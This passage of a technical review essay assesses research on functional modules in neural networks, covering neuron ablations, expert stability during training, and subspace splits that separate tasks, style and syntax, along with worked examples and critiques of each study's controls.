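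Longer lists of neurons capture more of a function but are less specific to it. Using alternative activations in the same model, Han and colleagues found that the top 0.05% of neurons accounted for a loss of 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points outside it. The top 5% accounted for losses of 43.0 and 16.6 points. These figures show no natural boundary between a module and the rest of the network. Specialisation is strongest in a small number of neurons and fades gradually among the rest.

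Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, and seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks share a prompt template, so the lists might reflect the prompts' wording. Han and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating the analysis on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The model chose correctly on both prompts of a pair 77% of the time for language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time for the reasoning domains, where guessing would give 25%. On those reasoning tasks, it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts.

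GPT-2's lists overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them, compared with an average of 4.4 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. GPT-2 therefore separated language from everything else but hardly separated the kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues argue that GPT-2 can represent what social and physical words mean, so the domains should have appeared in GPT-2 too if wording were enough to produce them.

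This comparison is less decisive than it looks. Attribution patching traces what makes a model prefer different answers to two prompts, but GPT-2 mostly did not prefer different answers. The patching scores for the reasoning tasks may therefore have been largely noise. If so, they could not have revealed any domains. A more direct check was to group the 46 tasks by how similar their prompts were. With the best measure of similarity, which compared the meanings of whole sentences, the groups matched the domains with a score of only 0.39, half the score for neurons. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons after Han and colleagues controlled for this similarity, although the effect was smaller than when they controlled for cruder measures of wording.

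### Functions that can be read but not removed

A domain can also be clearly detectable in a model's activity without having its own removable neurons. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, compared two sets of domains in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The first set contained four academic subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The second contained English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

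The researchers scored each neuron by the share of its activity that came from each domain. If a neuron's average activation (ignoring its sign) is 6 for Chinese text, 2 for Spanish and 1 each for English and code, Chinese accounts for 60% of the total. A neuron with no preference would have 25% for each. They excluded the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, because removing those damages performance in every domain. For each domain, they then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for it and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random neurons.

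When the domains were languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity in one domain, and the groups for different domains shared almost no members. Zeroing a group raised the model's prediction error on that group's domain by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 nats, depending on the model, while the average effect on the other domains was close to zero. Increases of this size mean that the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell to between about a sixth and about a thirtieth of its previous value.

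None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models reached the 60% threshold for an academic subject. Zeroing a subject's top neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points more than zeroing random neurons did, but it also lowered accuracy on the other subjects by 3 to 8 points. Armstrong and colleagues describe these results as flat, which slightly overstates the average result, since the loss was up to 2.4 times as large on the target subject. But zeroing the neurons for elementary science lowered accuracy on every subject, and for the other sets of neurons the loss was similar across subjects, which is very different from the result for languages.

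A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, could nonetheless identify the subject of a question from the models' activations more than 85% of the time. But the researchers could not find a set of neurons that they could remove to disable one subject without disabling the others.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Chinese and English use different tokens, so training on Chinese repeatedly adjusts some weights that matter little for English. Questions about biology and physics are written in much the same English, so training on them adjusts much the same weights. They conclude that separate groups of neurons form only where parts of the training data use different tokens.

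This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' results. Physical and formal reasoning tasks are also mostly in English, yet Han and colleagues found neurons that affected one much more than the other. The results may differ because Han and colleagues used models with at least 24 billion parameters, compared kinds of reasoning instead of school subjects, and chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by their activity. Armstrong and colleagues warn that choosing neurons by activity may miss some that matter. The "only" in their conclusion is premature until someone applies both methods to the same models and tasks.

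Even a group of neurons that separates cleanly may not have the function its name suggests. Armstrong and colleagues gave the models 150 mathematical word problems in English. Zeroing the neurons for code lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than zeroing random neurons did, while zeroing the neurons for English had a large effect in only one of the three models. The "code" neurons evidently contribute to something that mathematics and programming have in common. Removing them to stop a model from programming would also damage its mathematics, and tests on English, Spanish and Chinese text alone would not reveal this damage.

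All these researchers chose the functions in advance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, used an algorithm to choose them. It divides all of a model's neurons into a fixed number of modules and a collection of texts into the same number of groups. It moves one neuron or text at a time to the module or group that most improves a combined score. The score is higher when each module's neurons are highly active on the matching texts, and lower when some modules are very small.

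In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the algorithm produced modules that the researchers could label as programming, mathematics or writing. With 10 modules, one covered algorithmic programming in general, while with 20, separate modules covered topics such as debugging and systems programming. The activity of the modules also predicted what kind of text the model was processing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average activity of 15 modules was enough to classify 82% of new texts correctly.

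Armstrong and colleagues showed that neuron activity can predict a domain very well even when removing neurons does not isolate it. Yu and colleagues report no ablations, so the same may be true of their modules. Accurate prediction is also weak evidence that the boundaries between their modules are in the right places, because K-means, a standard clustering method, divided the neurons differently and still classified 79% of the texts correctly. Yu and colleagues' algorithm also assigns every neuron to exactly one module, even a neuron that serves both mathematics and programming, so the lack of overlap between modules is a result of the method and not a finding about the model.

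A failed search over neurons, like the one for academic subjects, does not rule out modules that don't line up with neurons. The four-neuron layer rotated across functions A and B shows how attribution patching would treat such modules. In this example, the readout of a₁ is the answer for A and the readout of b₁ is the answer for B, with a₁ = 4 and b₁ = 2.

If the alternative prompt changes a₁ to 0, the activations of neurons 1 and 3 both fall by 2.83. Each has a gradient of 0.71, so each gets a score of 2. If the alternative prompt changes b₁ to 0 instead, neuron 1's activation falls by 1.41 and neuron 3's rises by 1.41. Their gradients are 0.71 and −0.71, so each gets a score of 1. Neurons 2 and 4 score zero in both cases. The lists for A and B are therefore identical, and a researcher comparing them would conclude that the functions are not separate, even though each has its own subspace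 that can be removed.

Han and colleagues found a double dissociation between language and reasoning, and Armstrong and colleagues found one between languages. These results show that specialised neurons can be enough to find a module. No result of this kind could show that they are required, because a search limited to sets of neurons can't find any other kind of module. Even a search over neurons may not need to begin with specialised ones. When Zhang and colleagues converted T5, they grouped its neurons without knowing what any of them did, and only afterwards found that some groups favoured particular functions.

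### Whether groups settle before neurons

To find out whether modules settle before their neurons do, Zhang and colleagues trained new copies of T5 and Switch Transformer for 200,000 steps, saving a checkpoint of each model every 5,000 steps. For each sub-function, they ranked the neurons in a layer by average precision, and ranked the experts by the average score of their neurons. They calculated how closely each ranking matched the one from the previous checkpoint.

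The expert rankings reached a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive checkpoints after about 15% of training (30,000 steps), and the neuron rankings did so after about 75% (150,000 steps). Zhang and colleagues concluded that a coarse modular structure forms first and the functions of individual neurons develop later.

Averaging alone would not explain this. A group's average score usually changes less between checkpoints than a single neuron's score, because the neurons' ups and downs partly cancel. But averaging also shrinks the differences between groups, and the rankings depend on how large the changes are relative to those differences. Suppose the scores of neurons at a checkpoint have a lasting part and a temporary part, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between two checkpoints is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In random groups of 100 neurons, averaging divides both variances by 100,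 so the correlation is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01), which is still 0.5.

The result changes if the neurons in a group share some of their lasting variance. Suppose they share a tenth of it and the rest differs from neuron to neuron. The lasting variance of the group averages is then 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109, while the temporary variance is still 0.01. The correlation between checkpoints is 0.109/0.119, or about 0.92, for group averages, although it remains 0.5 for single neurons.

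As a control, Zhang and colleagues put the neurons into random groups 1,000 times and found that the rankings of these groups settled notably later than those of the experts. Averaging alone therefore cannot explain the result, and the neurons in an expert must have had something lasting in common early in training. As the example shows, though, what they shared can be small. The individual neurons may also have had it from the start, in which case the group did not come before the specialisation of its members. Averaging made a weak tendency in many neurons visible before their individual rankings had settled.

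Another objection applies only to T5. Zhang and colleagues grouped its neurons into experts at the last checkpoint, then traced those groups back through training. The early stability is still informative, because neurons that belong together at the end need not have had anything in common at the beginning. But the method cannot detect groups that formed early and later broke up. It also cannot show that grouping the neurons after 30,000 steps would have produced the same groups. To establish that, the researchers would have to regroup the neurons at every checkpoint and compare the members.

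Switch Transformer's experts exist before training begins, so it avoids this problem but cannot show that a network builds the groups by itself. It does show that the division of functions among ready-made groups can become stable while the neurons inside them are still changing places.

More recent models show a similar gap. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) follows two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE and OpenMoE, through their main phase of training on text. It scores each neuron by how much it contributes to its layer's output on text from a domain such as medicine or code. The score combines the neuron's activation, the length of its output vector and the router's weight for its expert. An expert's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. The table gives the median correlations between the rankings by these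 scores at neighbouring checkpoints.

| Model | Neurons | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| OpenMoE | 0.842 | 0.916 |

Expert rankings were the more stable of the two in 99% of the comparisons for OLMoE and 76% of those for OpenMoE. The main comparison did not include random groups of neurons, so it cannot show how much of the gap depends on which neurons are grouped together. The score also includes the router's weights, so expert rankings may be stable partly because the router has come to send similar text to the same experts.

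The changes among neurons, at least, were not a side effect of routing. Zhou and colleagues selected periods in which at most 5% of the routed load moved between experts but the correlation for neurons was below 0.90. When they repeated the measurement on different text, 209 of 240 such periods in OLMoE and 22 of 27 in OpenMoE met both conditions again. In all of these, more of the change came from neurons gaining or losing importance within their expert than from whole experts doing so. The changes were also not just noise from the choice of text, since the 1% of neurons in OLMoE that changed most changed in the same direction on different text 89% of the time.

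Their results also show a weakness in the measure that both groups of researchers used. Small changes between neighbouring checkpoints can add up, so a ranking can keep shifting even when each correlation is high. In OLMoE, the median correlation for neurons was 0.939 from one checkpoint to the next, but only 0.337 between the first checkpoint and the last. The 0.9 threshold that Zhang and colleagues used could therefore miss a great deal of slow change after the 15% mark, in experts as well as neurons.

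Most of this movement happens during the main phase of training. In the later stages, which turn a model into an assistant, the median correlation between checkpoints was above 0.99 for both neurons and experts. The largest change came when developers first trained the model on examples of good answers. At that step, the correlation for neurons was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another mixture-of-experts model.

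These findings count against the claim that neurons must finish specialising before a modular structure can become stable, but they do not show that modules can form from neurons with no specialisation. Zhou and colleagues found that the most important neurons for a domain were already quite distinct from those for other domains after 20 billion tokens of training, and that they stayed distinct while the rankings changed. A neuron can be specialised for code throughout training while its rank among the code neurons changes. These models seem to acquire a rough specialisation of neurons and experts together early in training, and the neurons that matter most keep changing afterwards.

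## Modules that are subspaces of the activations

Saha and colleagues extended the search for modules from sets of neurons to subspaces. Their method learns new coordinates for a layer's activity and assigns groups of them to different functions. They applied it to recurrent networks, image models and language models. In the recurrent networks, they also deleted each group of coordinates to see what the network could no longer do.

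### Three ways to divide a layer

Let h be the list of a layer's activations, with one number for each of its D neurons. The method multiplies h by a D × D matrix Q and divides the result into three blocks:

z = Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The block z_A holds the information for function A, z_B the information for function B, and z_rest everything else the layer represents. Without z_rest, Q would have to map unrelated information into z_A and z_B. To remove function A from a recurrent network, the researchers set z_A to zero, convert the result back into neuron activations with the inverse matrix Q⁻¹, and continue running the network from those activations.

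They compare three families of matrices:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the axes but keeps them at right angles, so each block can be a mixture of neurons.
- An invertible matrix can also stretch the space and tilt the axes towards each other, as long as another matrix can undo the change.

The researchers limit the condition number of the invertible matrices, which is the most that a matrix stretches any vector divided by the least. Each family contains the one before it, because reordered axes are still at right angles, and an orthogonal matrix leaves every length unchanged and so has the lowest possible condition number, 1.

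The narrowest family of matrices that separates two functions therefore shows how the layer arranges them. If a permutation is enough, each function has its own neurons. If separating them takes an orthogonal matrix, the functions have subspaces at right angles that are not aligned with the neurons, as in the four-neuron layer rotated across functions. If only an invertible matrix works, the functions have separate subspaces that are not at right angles.

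### Directions that are not at right angles

An example with two neurons shows why the last family matters. Suppose a layer represents the variable a along the direction (1, 0) and the variable b along (0.8, 0.6). If a = 2 and b = 5, the activations (h₁, h₂) are 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (6, 3). The next layer can recover b as h₂/0.6 = 5, and then a as h₁ − 0.8b = 6 − 4 = 2.

An orthogonal split divides this space into two perpendicular directions, and removing the activity along one leaves only the activity along the other. The table shows what the next layer reads after directions are removed from two orthogonal splits and one oblique split.

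| Split | Removed | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2 | 5 |
| Orthogonal, along the neurons | (1, 0) | −4 | 5 |
| Orthogonal, along the neurons | (0, 1) | 6 | 0 |
| Orthogonal, along b | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 6.6 |
| Orthogonal, along b | (0.8, 0.6) | 2 | −1.6 |
| Oblique | a's coordinate | 0 | 5 |
| Oblique | b's coordinate | 2 | 0 |

In the first split, removing (1, 0) disrupts a and leaves b intact, but removing (0, 1) disrupts both. The second split has the same problem with a and b swapped. No other orthogonal split does better, because b stays intact for every input only if the removed direction is (1, 0), and a stays intact only if it is (0.8, 0.6). Those two directions are not perpendicular, so they can't belong to the same orthogonal split.

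The oblique split uses the coordinates z_A = h₁ − 1.33h₂ and z_B = 1.67h₂, which turn (6, 3) back into (2, 5). Setting either coordinate to zero removes one variable and leaves the other unchanged, which is a perfect double dissociation. Setting z_A to zero and converting back gives 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), from which the next layer reads a = 0 and b = 5. Setting z_B to zero gives (2, 0), from which it reads a = 2 and b = 0.

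The matrix for this split has a condition number of 3. If b's direction were (0.98, 0.2) instead, the two directions would be almost parallel and the condition number would be about 10. An error of 0.1 in neuron 2 would then change the reading of b by 0.5, compared with 0.17 in the original example. Limiting the condition number excludes splits that are very sensitive to small errors.

### How the method learns a split

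Saha and colleagues train Q using the known right answers to the recurrent networks' tasks. They record a network's activations during trials of tasks A and B, and attach a linear readout to each block. One readout must produce the answers to task A from z_A alone, and the other the answers to task B from z_B alone. Training adjusts Q and the readouts to reduce the sum of the two errors, plus a term that keeps Q within its family.

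This objective rewards each block for containing enough information for its task, but the network may not depend on the block, since z_rest may hold a redundant copy. The objective also doesn't penalise z_A for containing information about task B. Training therefore doesn't guarantee the results of the ablations.

However, the training and the test are not completely independent. Every 100 rounds of training, the researchers estimated how much each removal damaged its own task, and at the end kept the version with the highest estimate. They then ran the final ablations on 500 new trials of each task.

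For image and language models that others had already trained, they used contrastive learning, which brings some pairs of inputs closer together and pushes others apart. Suppose the starting image is a photograph of a cat. Its content counterpart might be the same photograph repainted in an impressionist style, while its style counterpart is a different scene in the style of the original. The loss for the content block is

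loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s⁻/τ)]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the image and its content counterpart, measured only in the content block. The sum is over the similarities s⁻ between the image and the other images. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls as the two versions of the cat move together and other images move away. The style block has the same kind of loss with the style counterpart. Neither loss depends on how the model later uses its activations.

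### Motion and colour

Saha and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks of 256 neurons on a task that neuroscientists have also given to monkeys. Each network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, along with a context signal that indicates which one to report. Each trial lasts 50 time steps, and the network's decision comes from the last ten. The neurons use the tanh nonlinearity, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

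The table shows the networks' average accuracy after the researchers removed each block of an invertible split at every time step.

| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The researchers summarise such results with a double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones. Removing the motion subspace reduced performance by 36.4 percentage points on motion and 3.6 on colour, while removing the colour subspace reduced it by 31.4 points on colour and 2.6 on motion. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Because the index uses the worse figure of each kind, a selective result for one subspace can't make up for an unselective result for the other.

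If the result is negative, the researchers set it to zero. An index of zero can therefore mean that the removals did nothing or that they damaged both tasks equally.

They describe an index close to 1 as a perfect dissociation, but this task can't produce an index that high. With two possible answers, a network that has lost all information about motion is still correct half the time by chance, so its accuracy falls by only about 37 points. A score of 0.28 is about three-quarters of the maximum possible on this task.

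Only the invertible family produced this separation. The researchers tried blocks of 2 to 50 dimensions for each function, and sets of neurons and orthogonal splits both scored close to zero at every size. The invertible splits scored 0.277 on average with 15 dimensions for each function, and larger blocks raised the score only a little. So motion and colour each depended on a small part of the 256-dimensional space, but the two parts were at an oblique angle to each other.

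However, removing everything outside the modules lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so the modules were not self-contained. A readout could recover the answer from the motion block's recorded activity, but the running network also relied on dimensions that both tasks shared.

The researchers compared these subspaces with directions found by a simpler method, which uses regression to find the single direction that best predicts each variable. The motion direction accounted for 77% of the variation in the motion evidence, the colour direction accounted for 76% of the variation in the colour evidence, and the two were almost perpendicular. But removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network did not need them to perform the task.

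Recording more of the same activity may not reveal what a network depends on. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) demonstrates this with two linear recurrent networks that produce identical activity, although only one has a connection from a variable y to a variable x. In a simple version, x halves at each time step and y starts at zero. The connection adds y to x, so it has no effect while y stays at zero. If an experimenter changes y, x changes only in the network with the connection.

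### Networks trained on many tasks

The motion-colour networks learned only two functions, but in 2019 a team of neuroscientists trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks, most of them common in animal experiments. Some tasks required responding towards or away from a stimulus, while others involved comparing two stimuli or remembering one during a delay. An extra input indicated which task to perform.

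The team measured how much each neuron's response varied across the conditions of each task, then grouped neurons with similar profiles. In one network, they found about 15 clusters. Removing one of them mainly impaired performance on the tasks that required a response in the opposite direction.

They also found a double dissociation between two tasks in which the network received two kinds of stimuli and had to attend to one of them. Removing one group of neurons disabled the task of attending to the first kind but left the other task intact, and removing a second group had the opposite effect. Both tasks required a third group.

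The number of clusters depended on the nonlinearity. The team trained 256 networks with different designs and compared those that had learned all 20 tasks. More than 80% of the networks that used ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive, had more than five clusters. About 80% of those that used tanh, or tanh with negative values set to zero, had only two, the minimum the clustering method allowed.

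Saha and colleagues describe this as a conclusion that tanh networks lack modular structure, which goes somewhat further than the original claim. The 2019 team suggested that methods based on the whole pattern of activity might work better for networks without clusters. They also pointed out that linearly mixing the neurons of a clustered network would hide the clusters among single neurons but preserve how the network builds tasks from shared components.

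Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied these shared components in networks trained on 15 similar tasks. A dynamical motif is a recurring pattern in how a network's activity develops over time. To remember a direction, for example, a network can use a ring of stable states, one for each direction. The stimulus pushes the activity towards one state, where it stays after the stimulus has gone. Several memory tasks in the same network used the same ring.

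When it was time to respond, the ring rotated into directions that affected the network's output. In a softplus network with 128 neurons, Driscoll and colleagues removed a cluster of neurons that was most active during delayed responses. The ring then barely rotated, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. Activity during the earlier stimulus period hardly changed. The cluster thus performed a step that several tasks shared.

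In tanh networks, the researchers found that few neurons were silent for any part of a task, but parts with similar requirements still produced similar patterns of variation across the neurons. They concluded that these networks also had clusters, "simply not aligned to unit axes". They based this conclusion on recorded activity. The lesions they describe removed sets of neurons from a softplus network, so the researchers did not show that a cluster could be removed cleanly from a tanh network.

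*Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* later also found differences between kinds of computation in a network trained on the same 15 tasks. Disturbances had comparatively local effects during tasks that required an immediate reaction, while for memory tasks the network developed pathways that spanned the delay.

Saha and colleagues tested the tanh case by removing subspaces. They trained softplus and tanh networks with 256 neurons on 11 of these tasks, and both kinds reached more than 95% accuracy on every task. They then tried to separate Anti, in which the network must respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, from DM1, in which it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. These two tasks share no computational requirements.

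They first measured each neuron's fractional task variance, a measure of selectivity from the 2019 work:

FTV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

V_A and V_B are the variances of the neuron's activity across trials of task A and task B. A neuron with variances of 0.9 and 0.1 has an FTV of 0.8, while equal variances give zero. The researchers called a neuron specialised if its FTV was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning its variance in one task was more than three times its variance in the other. By this measure, 74% of neurons in the softplus network were specialised, but only 30% in the tanh network.

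Brains can look more like the tanh networks. The 2019 team calculated the same measure for neurons in the frontal eye field (a region that helps control eye movements) of monkeys performing two tasks that required attention to different features of the same stimulus. Most neurons fell into a broad group around zero.

The table shows the double dissociation index for Anti and DM1.

| Division | Softplus network | Tanh network |
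|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Selecting the most specialised neurons gave most of the separation in the softplus network but none in the tanh network, because removing those neurons from the tanh network damaged the wrong task too much. A learned permutation, which can choose neurons by a better rule than their rank, reached a separation of only 0.08. Subspaces separated the same two tasks much better.

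Two things could explain why 30% of the tanh neurons are specialised and yet form no usable module. A neuron can be selective without being causally specialised, and fractional task variance ignores the size of a neuron's activity. A neuron with variances of 3 and 1 gets the same score as one with variances of 0.003 and 0.001, although the second may contribute almost nothing.

The index of 0.47 is well short of perfect separation. These tasks count a response as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that responded in random directions would still be right a fifth of the time. That would limit the index to about 0.8. The softplus network came close to this limit, whereas the tanh network's tasks still shared a good deal.

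Even so, the tanh result is evidence against the composition claim, which says that a module can have its own function only if its neurons do. In a trained network, the researchers could disrupt either task much more than the other by removing a subspace of the activations, which two methods of choosing neurons had failed to do. The result does not prove that no set of neurons would work, because 256 neurons form far too many sets to test.

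The same result is weaker evidence against the identification claim, that researchers must find specialised neurons before they can find modules. Saha and colleagues ranked the neurons by fractional task variance, assigned those at one end to Anti and those at the other to DM1, and began the orthogonal search from there. They then began the invertible search from the orthogonal solution. The neurons at the starting point produced an index of zero, so the later training must have created most of the separation. But a search that began from a random rotation would show more clearly whether information about single neurons is necessary. The researchers mention this starting point only for the multitask networks, so the motion-colour result may be better evidence.

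Their results support the idea that tanh networks have functional structure that does not line up with neurons. They say the results confirm the hypothesis of Driscoll and colleagues, but the subspaces they separated belong to whole tasks, while a motif is a component that several tasks can share. Nobody has shown that the two kinds of module match. The method also failed to separate two pairs of tasks with overlapping requirements, as we would expect if the network's natural parts were motifs.

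### Images and sentences

For image models, Saha and colleagues tried to separate content, such as the objects in a picture and their layout, from style, such as texture and colour. They repainted each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training images. Their test set combined 100 new photographs with 100 new styles, so every test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style.

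They evaluated the subspaces with nearest-neighbour retrieval, rather than by removing them from the models and measuring the effect on behaviour. For each test image, they found the 99 images with the most similar activations in the style block and counted how many shared its style. They then repeated this count of style matches using the content block. The selectivity ratio for style is the average count for the style block divided by the average count for the content block. If the style block finds 60 matches on average and the content block finds 6, the ratio is 10. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The ratio for content is calculated in the same way from matches in content, with the blocks reversed.

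These are the ratios for Swin-Base, a transformer that processes images:

| Family | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Orthogonal | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Invertible | 16.08 | 5.26 |

The best division of the neurons barely separated content from style, while the invertible transformation separated them strongly but unevenly. An image's nearest neighbour in the content block shared its style only 14% as often as its nearest neighbour in the style block did. However, the nearest neighbour in the style block shared the image's content 69% as often as the one in the content block did. The style block therefore retained a lot of information about content, and a model might still recognise many objects after the content block was removed.

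The three families ranked in the same order in most other image models. ConvNeXt Base, a network that scans images with learned filters, reached ratios of 15.3 for style and 10.1 for content with an invertible transformation. The main exceptions were the ResNets, older filter-based networks whose ratios stayed below 1.3. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets represent style in a way that linear transformations cannot easily separate.

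A harder test used images whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The content block tended to retrieve images with the same shape, as intended. But both blocks were good at retrieving images with the same broad type of texture, so this test gives little evidence that style was confined to the style block.

For language models, the two functions were syntax (a sentence's grammatical structure) and semantics (what it says). The researchers trained the transformations on 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence that had the same structure but different content words. They tested each block on 627 new sentences. In the syntax test, the block had to find one sentence with the same structure among 70 paraphrases. In the semantics test, it had to find one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same structure.

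The syntax score is the syntax block's accuracy minus the semantics block's accuracy, divided by the syntax block's accuracy. If the syntax block finds the right sentence 80% of the time and the semantics block 20%, the score is 0.75. The table gives the syntax score first and the semantics score second, for the case where each block had only one attempt.

| Model | Permutation | Orthogonal | Invertible |
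|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

(The main text of the paper attributes the Pythia 410M scores to GPT-2 XL, but the caption and the appendix show that they belong to Pythia 410M.)

Orthogonal splits did far better than permutations in all three models. Allowing oblique axes usually helped further, but made no real difference to Pythia 410M's semantics score. A similar separation appeared in different layers of GPT-2 XL.

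It's less clear that the blocks represent syntax and semantics in general. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, which makes them easier to match. They think the syntax result is more striking because sentences with the same structure rarely had the same word in the same position. But two of their examples with the same structure, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting", have "through", "their" and "when" in the same positions. A block that tracked small words like these could do well on this test without representing grammar more broadly.

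The abstract nonetheless claims that content and style, and syntax and semantics, "dissociate under subspace ablation". Looking for neighbours in only one block ignores the other blocks, but the experiments did not run the rest of the model on the reduced activity. The image experiments used activations near the end of each model, and the language experiments averaged the activations over all the words in a sentence. These tests show that a linear transformation can sort the information, but not that the model uses the subspaces separately. Armstrong and colleagues' results show why this difference matters, since a probe could detect academic subjects but ablating neurons could not isolate them.

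Saha and colleagues recognise this limitation and propose removing the content subspace to check whether a model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures. For language, researchers could remove the syntax subspace and check whether the model makes more errors in subject-verb agreement but still chooses words with the right meaning. Until someone runs such tests, the evidence for functional modules in these models is much weaker than in the recurrent networks.

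The researchers also used the subspaces to predict human brain activity. The style subspaces predicted activity in early visual areas better than the content subspaces, while the content subspaces were better for later areas that help recognise objects. In language areas, the semantics subspace predicted activity better than the syntax subspace, but the model's full activations did better than either. These results suggest that the subspaces capture differences that also matter in the brain, but they are correlations and don't show that an image or language model depends on one subspace for one function.

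Each of these experiments separated only two functions. The index for Anti and DM1 doesn't measure damage to the other nine tasks, so a subspace that looks specialised for Anti might also be essential for a memory task. Han and colleagues' evidence from neuron ablations is broader. A comparable test of subspaces would divide a network among many functions at once and measure how removing each subspace affects every function. Saha and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to such divisions.

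## Whether a search for subspaces can produce false modules

An invertible transformation of a 256-neuron layer has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so a sceptic could argue that a search over such transformations would find a split in any network. If every network had modules for every pair of functions, calling a network modular would not distinguish it from any other.

A simple example supports part of this objection. Suppose two neurons feed two outputs directly, with y_A = h₁ + h₂ and y_B = h₁ + 2h₂. The activations (3, 1) then give outputs of 4 and 5. We can use the outputs as new coordinates, z_A = y_A and z_B = y_B. Setting z_A to zero and converting back gives the activations (−5, 5), which change y_A to 0 and leave y_B at 5. Setting only z_B to zero gives (8, −4), which leave y_A at 4 and change y_B to 0.

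This is a perfect double dissociation, and the same method works for any two weighted sums of a layer's activations unless one is a multiple of the other. An oblique split between two outputs is therefore almost always possible at the end of a network, so we learn very little about how the network works by finding one.

The trick doesn't explain the separations that Saha and colleagues found in recurrent networks, because both tasks in each pair use the same outputs. The motion-colour networks, for example, use the same two outputs for both kinds of decision. But a search could still find a false split earlier in the computation, so the researchers ran several controls.

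### Controls on the search

Some of the tasks in the multitask networks overlap. DlyDM1 adds a delay between the two stimuli that the network compares in DM1, and CtxDM1 adds a second set of stimuli that the network must ignore. If the search could split any two tasks, it should separate even DM1 from these variants. The table shows the highest double dissociation index for each pair across all the block sizes and condition-number limits the researchers tried with invertible transformations.

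| Pair of tasks | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Anti and DM1 | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| DM1 and DlyDM1 | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| DM1 and CtxDM1 | 0.048 | 0.002 |

The scores for Anti and DM1 match those in the paper's main results, so they were best cases. The overlapping pairs had the same advantage, but their scores still stayed near zero.

These failures also count against the explanation that a subspace might pass the test by containing only the input signal that identifies its task. Removing such a subspace for Anti would disrupt Anti, because the network would no longer receive that signal, and would have no effect on DM1. But DM1, DlyDM1 and CtxDM1 also have their own signals, and the search did not separate these three tasks. This isn't conclusive, because a network without the signal for DM1 might perform a similar task instead and still answer correctly.

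The index is never negative, so a score of zero could mean that the removals damaged both tasks, as we would expect if the tasks share their machinery, or that they had no effect because the search had failed. Reporting the four separate losses would distinguish these cases.

Saha and colleagues tested whether the search could produce false modules in the motion-colour networks. They compared each learned transformation with 100 random ones that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions. They also repeated the search five times per network after shuffling the correct answers. Across ten networks, the average index was 0.261 for the learned transformations, 0.0009 for the random ones and 0.010 for the shuffled answers. In every network, the learned transformation had a higher index than all of its controls.

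The random transformations show that flexibility alone isn't enough to produce false modules, but a sceptic is worried about flexibility combined with a search. The shuffled answers are a better control because they keep the search, but shuffling also breaks the link between the network's activity and the answers, so the search has nothing to learn. Neither control tests a search with the true answers in a network that performs both tasks without separate parts. The overlapping task pairs come closest to testing this.

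The controls for image models have a similar gap. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels for Swin-Base, both selectivity ratios stayed close to 1, the value for no separation. They then tried to separate exact content from digit category, using handwritten digits in 100 styles. These properties can't be independent, because an image's exact content determines which digit it shows, so a block that identifies the content must also identify the digit. As expected, the search failed to separate them, and the content block was better than the "category" block at finding images of the same digit.

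This shows that the method can report a failure when separation is logically impossible, but not what happens when separation is possible and the model doesn't use it. An untrained image model would be a useful test, because random weights can preserve much information about an image's colours and shapes. If the search also separated content from style in an untrained model, the result would reflect the images more than anything learned in training. Saha and colleagues do not report this control.

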